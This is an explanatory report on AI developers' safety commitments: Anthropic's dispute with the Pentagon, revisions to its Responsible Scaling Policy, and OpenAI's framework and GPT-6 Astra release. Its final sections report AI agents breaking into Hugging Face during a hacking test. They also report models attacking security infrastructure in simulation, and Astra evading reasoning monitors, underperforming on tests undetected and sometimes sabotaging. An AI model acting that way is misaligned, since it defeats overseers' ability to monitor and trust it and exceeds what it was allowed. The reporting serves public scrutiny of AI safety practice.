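Of the three companies, Meta came closest to revising its rule openly, because it said who could now use its models. None of the companies had to give up much to keep its old rule until the Pentagon became a serious customer for general-purpose AI, and by then all three wanted the business.

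### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic had never banned military work. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial terms and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

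In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of a new deployment. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged drafts by email for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if they could not agree.

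The company gave different reasons for the two limits. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) opposes mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The statement opposes fully autonomous weapons because current models are too unreliable. Amodei accepted partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense".

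NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered in December to consider exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called them in real time. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but a general could reasonably see this as having to ask a vendor for permission during an operation.

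Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

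On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that new contract wording from the Pentagon "made virtually no progress" on the two uses. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

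### The penalty and the court rulings

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, which Anthropic received on March 4, was narrower and covered the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon, as Amodei told customers the next day.

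On the morning of March 4, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and written "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticizing them in public, and had given it no chance to respond first. The law at issue in California was meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic was one. Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government had largely stopped claiming otherwise. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

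The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on the second law, which Congress passed in 2018. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

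Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier could count as a risk whatever its motives. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, so it could make a future version refuse work that the Pentagon considered lawful. The Pentagon would eventually need new versions because it could not rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber". Though it was reviewing a different decision, the majority also disagreed with Lin about the cause of the dispute, taking the view that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for the company's statements about AI safety.

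Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic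 a supply chain risk*).

If the ruling stands, it makes a public promise like Anthropic's riskier, because a supplier that openly keeps its limits when a big customer objects may lose the business of that customer's contractors as well. A supplier can avoid that risk by quietly dropping its limits.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defense-related customers by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model.

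These figures are Anthropic's own forecasts, and Lin's injunction blocked much of the damage. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts had not ended. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cybersecurity. The refusal may have helped the company with staff and customers who admired the decision, but nobody has measured that effect.

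But Amodei had to decide on February 26, before anyone knew how the courts would rule. The company could have signed and kept the contract, but it refused despite the threat of losing billions. Under the seven outcomes, this counts as a pledge kept at a cost. In the same month, the company revised its safety framework to drop its original promise to pause.

Anthropic kept its side of the pledge by refusing to sell Claude for the two uses. It can't tell whether the Pentagon respected the limits, because it cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had built safeguards into the models, but the California court found that the limits in the Pentagon's terms were purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

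### What OpenAI accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many of his other vendors had never raised such concerns. Hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The Intercept (2026) quoted Altman as writing that the deal included "human responsibility for the use of force" and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance, but noted that the public had no way to check this.

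OpenAI said it had three red lines: its technology would not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said its Pentagon deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's" (OpenAI (2026)), and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

The contract, though, lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and it cites Directive 3000.09. That directive does not generally require a human in the loop, and the Pentagon can change it, so the clause mostly holds the Pentagon to rules it writes itself. The surveillance limit had the same weakness, because Amodei's main worry was surveillance that is currently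 legal. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best". Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI has one protection that Anthropic lacked. It runs the models itself in the cloud, with its own staff and with software that screens for forbidden uses, and does not install them on drones or other devices. This means OpenAI can notice a violation if the Pentagon lets it see enough. But a cloud-only model can still help choose targets, and the screening software can enforce only the limits that the contract allows.

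In a message to staff, Amodei called the deal's protections "safety theater". After the message leaked, he apologized for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Some employees at rival companies supported Anthropic despite their employers' contracts. More than 100 Google workers had asked their company for similar limits on its Gemini models, and employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Google had promised nearly the same limits in 2018, so its workers were partly asking it to restore a limit they had already won.

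### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. The Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude and was still using it in the conflict in April, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. On March 5, Amodei promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost so that troops would not lose them "in the middle of major combat operations".

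Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system, the successor to the project that Google left, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

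According to The Next Web, Amodei responded in June that such use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human makes the final decision. He did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. That is consistent with the California court's findings about the company's access, and it means Anthropic could not have said much more.

Amodei is right about the wording. Anthropic had ruled out surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Software that suggests targets in Iran to a human officer falls under neither limit. Amodei's February statement listed operational planning among the uses the company was proud of. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic broke its promise in Iran.

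Many people who worry about military AI fear that officers will approve a machine's suggestions faster than they can check them, and this promise doesn't address that. A thousand targets in a day is one about every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once and planners prepare some targets long in advance, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone rushed. But Anthropic's terms set no minimum for how carefully a person must check a target, so someone who clicks "approve" after a few seconds still satisfies them. Directive 3000.09 has the same gap because it doesn't define "appropriate" judgment.

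Anthropic's defenders could argue that a broader limit might have achieved less. The Pentagon rejected even two narrow exceptions, covering uses it said it had no plans to pursue, and a company that refused all targeting work would have lost its place with the Pentagon, and any influence that came with it, much sooner. That seems plausible. But Google's 2018 promise was broader and lasted more than six years, although for most of that time the Pentagon needed Google much less than it later needed Anthropic.

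The narrow wording also means Anthropic could drop its limit on weapons without breaching it. The company objects to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough, and it has offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. If that work succeeds, Anthropic could lift the limit and truthfully say that its condition had been met. Its objection to mass surveillance doesn't depend on how good the models are, and better models would strengthen it.

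## What did Anthropic promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and what changed?

In February 2026, while holding out against the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up a promise that was older and much broader than the two limits it kept. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 19, 2023, the company sorted all AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

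A chess program would be at ASL-1 because it poses no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic placed the chatbots of 2023 at ASL-2 because the information they could give about weapons was not much more useful than a search engine's. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone causing a catastrophe, or if it showed even a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 and above, but promised to set the tests for each level by the time it had a model at the level below.

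Each level required its own safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic would test its models every three months and whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training scale that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The tests had to leave enough margin for a passing model's effective compute to grow about sixfold before the model became dangerous. If a model reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready, the pause commitment applied.

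The first version of the policy had a narrow escape clause, which GovAI quotes in a footnote. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help prevent it.

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since. It describes the changes in a changelog at the end of the policy, most recently in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and in shorter summaries on its website. It disclosed some of the main weakenings much more clearly than others:

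| Version | Weakening | Disclosure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Broader escape clause | Missing from the changelog | Quietly revised |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent tests, no fixed margin | Explained in the changelog | Openly revised |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level in advance | In the changelog, missing from the web summary | Between open and quiet |
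| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | In both, as a "minor revision" on the website | Openly revised |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause commitment | Explained at length, though the announcement never used the word "pause" | Openly revised |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Nuclear and radiological risks removed | Missing from the announcement, unexplained in the policy | Quietly revised |
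| 3.1 and 3.4, April and July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research | In the changelog, though the website called the first change minor | Openly revised |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff see unredacted risk reports | Explained in the changelog | Openly revised |

### Version 2 and the late tests

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic presented version 2 as the product of a year's experience with the first. It had found that testing every three months kept its teams running tests when they should have been improving them, so it changed the interval to six months. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet predict how much further a model could safely grow. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help would previously have triggered ASL-3, but under version 2 it would only prompt more testing and faster preparation.

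Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research. Under version 1, a model only had to pass a set of tests chosen in advance. The revised policy required Anthropic to argue that the model was still far from a threshold, and to seek criticism of that argument from its own staff and outside experts.

The broader escape clause was in a footnote. It applied if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards, even if the rival was not a bad actor and no catastrophe was near. This fairly describes ordinary competition between AI companies. The changelog entry for version 2 covers the changes Anthropic considered most notable in some detail, but omits this one. The footnote was public, but readers had to compare the two versions to learn that the clause had been broadened. According to GovAI, the clause made all of Anthropic's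 commitments conditional in principle.

In the same update, Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully complied with version 1. It had finished its most recent tests three days late and had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it thought were better. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or try several times, and in one field the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right for the models of 2024. They were still breaches, and outsiders learned about them because the company chose to disclose them. Anthropic then relaxed two of the rules it had failed to meet, the deadline and the margin.

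### The weeks before Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. In the original policy, Anthropic had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 by this point, but it dropped that promise less than eight weeks before the release, in version 2.1. It explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not all develop together, level by level. A model might be alarming in biology long before it could do a researcher's job. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

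The explanation makes sense, and version 2.1 did define some higher thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But under the old promise, the company would have had to decide how to recognize the next danger before it had a product to sell, whereas now it can reconsider the list and change nothing. On its website, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned only the additions.

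Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, eight days before the release. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that a biological attack was more likely to come from one of many users who had bypassed Claude's restrictions than from someone who had stolen the model, and that few employees would be capable of stealing it.

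That may be true, but Anthropic reached this conclusion eight days before it had to meet the standard, which makes it hard to tell whether the company could have met it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, complained at the time that Anthropic had lowered the standard at the last minute.

The other half of the ASL-3 promise, protection against misuse, is the best evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's behavior. The company built classifiers, smaller models that screen users' questions and Claude's answers for help with weapons. It turned them on even though it was not certain that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers. It kept this part of the promise, and it describes the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable.

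### What version 3 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still described in its own text as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic deleted that language in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections, but its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. For example, Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the developer's models, and that the developer's own chief executive could not get around the rules on using them. It expects this to require roughly Security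 Level 4 on the research organization RAND's scale, a level meant to stop state-level thieves. Under the old policy, Anthropic itself would have had to achieve this kind of security, but it now says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own.

GovAI points out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. In the model of two rivals deciding whether to race, the old policy amounted to restraint until Anthropic saw its rival cheat, and the new one is closer to racing until it sees its rival hold back. If every company adopts the new approach, none has a reason to strengthen its safeguards first.

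Anthropic also replaced its two thresholds for AI research with one. The lower of the two had been a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised a few months earlier. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

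Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyberattacks, which it had been assessing but had never made a formal category. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may no longer think these risks are likely to lead to catastrophe, but Anthropic did not say so.

An appendix still contains a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the new research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither condition holds in a close race where at least one competitor lacks strong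 safeguards, which is when pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. In such a race, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the public more. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering all its released models and some that it uses only internally. The report must estimate the overall risk and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it, as well as covering the tests and safeguards that make up most of the system card released with each model. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals would create the same danger anyway, the report needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company.

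Independent experts must review a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic has also tried out such reviews before the policy required them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined parts of the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their work, though it redacted nothing. In a full review under the policy, reviewers would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked.

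The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to achieve it.

The Roadmap has worked about as well as one could expect from a list of goals. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the first deadline for its experimental security projects from May 15 to September 30, explaining that it had put the staff on more urgent security work. It also decided not to set a new goal on data retention after finishing an internal report on it. It logged both decisions publicly. Anthropic met its goal of getting better at finding ways around Claude's safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty program combined on October 6, almost three months early, according to its *Previous goals*. On October 19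 it added a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

A company that sets its own goals and grades itself can always look reliable by choosing easy ones. But Anthropic's public log makes it harder for the company to drop a goal quietly. The companies that stopped mentioning their emissions targets for 2020 kept no such log.

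### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' objections

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while others kept going without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argues that the strictest safeguards would be hard to achieve alone. It cites RAND's view that Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations, is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community.

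GovAI also reports a second argument, about incentives. If crossing a threshold requires very expensive safeguards or even a pause, a company has a strong motive to conclude that it hasn't crossed it. When the tests are ambiguous, as they were for Claude Opus 4.6, people can reach that conclusion without lying. A promise to pause could therefore make the company's statements about risk less honest.

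Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it on the day of its release in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was more direct than the official announcement, calling the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in the new version. He also conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself in advance.

Anthropic staff helped to create that impression, as Habryka and others complained. GovAI agrees that the company let people believe the promise was binding and failed to correct them. Anthropic also supports the critics' reading in the introduction to its new policy, where it says the old one committed it to keep risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description leaves out the escape clause, under which the behavior of other developers mattered a great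 deal.

Zvi thinks hardly any meaningful commitments about releasing models are left. Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe enough, but it also decides what counts as a good argument. The old policy had some of this problem too, since Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. But once Anthropic decided that a model had, the policy required a specific response, and outsiders could see whether Anthropic complied.

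GovAI's reviewers were at first rather negative, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause might have allowed it not to. They thought the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and offered something else. Using the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that it was adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot. The reviewers preferred that it drop the promise openly, and they thought the Risk Reports and the Roadmap were worth having.

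GovAI still had several objections. A pause by a leading company would have been an expensive, believable warning, and a report calling the risk unacceptable will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many of them modeled on Anthropic's, and they could now weaken their own without adding any transparency in return. Anthropic could also have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. GovAI also argues that if the problem is collective action, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation.

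GovAI's preference for honesty is persuasive if the old promise was certain to fail, but nobody can now know whether it was. Because of the promise, Anthropic had already built safeguards that it might otherwise have postponed. The prospect of publicly breaking the promise might also have led the company to delay somewhat, even if it never paused for long.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

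An older dispute is about a promise that does not appear in any version of the policy. In a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic wrote that it finished training its first Claude model in spring 2022 but used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Anthropic also wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

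In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests, and several people objected that they had not expected this. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As Branwen understood it, Anthropic would build frontier models to study them, but would release only its second-best ones and wait for others to release more capable models first.

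The essay describes what the company had done and preferred to do, but it contains no promise. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't contain one either. It ties a model's release to the safeguards around it, not to what rivals have released, so Anthropic could comply with every version while selling the most capable model in the world. The current appendix includes rules for when the company is in the lead. If Amodei made a promise in private, Anthropic has broken it, but the public evidence can't establish whether he made one.

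### How the research threshold moved

Most revisions since February 2026 have been small, and some have strengthened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. It also lets the company show the unredacted report to as few as 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

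Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and it is hard to say whether the policy became stricter or looser overall. The Roadmap had described damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the current policy requires only comparable damage, which is stricter. But the model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, which could make the threshold hard to reach.

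The threshold for automated research changed twice. It matters more than the others because automatic outside review and the remaining promises to delay both depend on it. The February wording could have meant either that AI doubled researchers' productivity or that it doubled the pace of progress. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the second meaning. If a normal year's progress equals a ninefold increase in effective compute, doubling the pace means an 81-fold increase (nine times nine) in a year. Doubling researchers' output would probably achieve less than that, since progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. Anthropic said on its website that this did not significantly change the policy, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

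Version 3.4 also ruled out counting the threshold as crossed when AI research tools only keep progress steady, even if progress would have slowed sharply without them. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might stay steady. That reason is coherent, but both changes also meant that fewer situations would count.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new definition among the changes to the policy and puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures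 in the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

On November 10, 2026, in an amendment to its prospectus for investors, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders can't check the forecasts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

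The announcement gives some support to the argument about incentives, since Anthropic declared the threshold met once doing so no longer risked a pause. But the company was also about to sell shares, and it may have been candid because securities law punishes misleading statements to investors.

The threshold is roughly the higher of the two that Anthropic set for AI research under version 2. That version would have required Anthropic to pause at this threshold if it lacked security against theft by states, unless it used its escape clause. Under version 3.4, its own plan is mainly to pursue ambitious security projects, improve testing of its safeguards and models, and keep detailed records of its AI development, which it searches for threats using AI. In May, Anthropic thought AI might reach the threshold as soon as early 2027, and it set January 1, 2027, as the target for those records.

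It is also unclear whether the stricter parts of the new policy apply yet. The policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. The day before the filing, Anthropic said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet that threshold. The promise to delay can apply to a model the company will build soon, but only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close behind.

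## How have OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers revised their safety frameworks?

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Several of the largest developers have since weakened their promises about how they would handle a dangerous model, but tightened some other rules.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It rated each model both without and with safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

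### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium levels. OpenAI can now deploy a model at the High level if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the old rules, OpenAI was to repeat its tests with the safeguards on and use the new score, a method it now calls flawed. That criticism seems right, since a model that refuses a test question may still answer it for someone who knows how to trick it.

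The new method relies much more on judgment. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a delegate can decide with or without the group, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, because it did not think the harms met its definition of severe. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. Several of the conditions for a Critical rating changed too:

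| Ability | Critical in 2023 if the model could | Rule since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Critical if it can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| AI research | Do AI research fully autonomously | Critical if it is a superhuman researcher, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
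| Survival | Profitably survive and copy itself with minimal instruction | Research category |
| Known biological weapons | Enable anyone to make one | High if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training |

OpenAI's change to the hacking criteria made its framework stricter, because a model no longer has to be able to break into everything to count as Critical. The other three changes loosened it. OpenAI explained the new categories in its change log but did not mention that it had raised the threshold for AI research or removed one of the triggers for biology.

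The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are tighter than those in the escape clause Anthropic added six months earlier, which could apply before a rival had passed a threshold.

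In the change log, OpenAI described this clause as an approach to "maintaining responsible safeguards", which gives little indication that the safeguards may get weaker. But OpenAI said plainly in its announcement of the new framework that it might adjust its requirements, so this counts as an open revision.

### Did the release of GPT-6 Astra follow the framework?

Under the 2025 framework, if a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework includes pages of example safeguards for the High level but none for Critical. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

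On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. The company paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls.

OpenAI was already under pressure because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

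On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical and announced that the company's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The company shelved the next version, then in November released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical.

OpenAI can argue that it had specified a Critical standard by the time one was needed. In August it required stronger isolation for risky workloads and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Only work that met the requirements continued, which is roughly what the framework was meant to achieve. The framework doesn't require OpenAI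 to publish the standard.

But on August 18 OpenAI was still defining and introducing the new requirements while some Astra training continued. The company also did not formally rate Astra until it was ready to declare the safeguards sufficient, so at no point was Astra officially Critical and the halt clearly in force. A developer can avoid a halt entirely if it is able to delay rating a model until the safeguards are finished.

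OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on mostly encouraging test results. When people tried to trick the model into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation OpenAI based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

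OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. The framework requires OpenAI's argument for a Critical model's safeguards to remain sound despite any such ability it discovers. OpenAI said that these results came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. This offers some reassurance about how Astra tends to behave, but it doesn't make the monitors better at catching a model that tries to evade them.

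The release complied with the framework in the narrow sense that OpenAI's leaders, whom the framework allows to make that decision, judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether it kept its promise to halt development.

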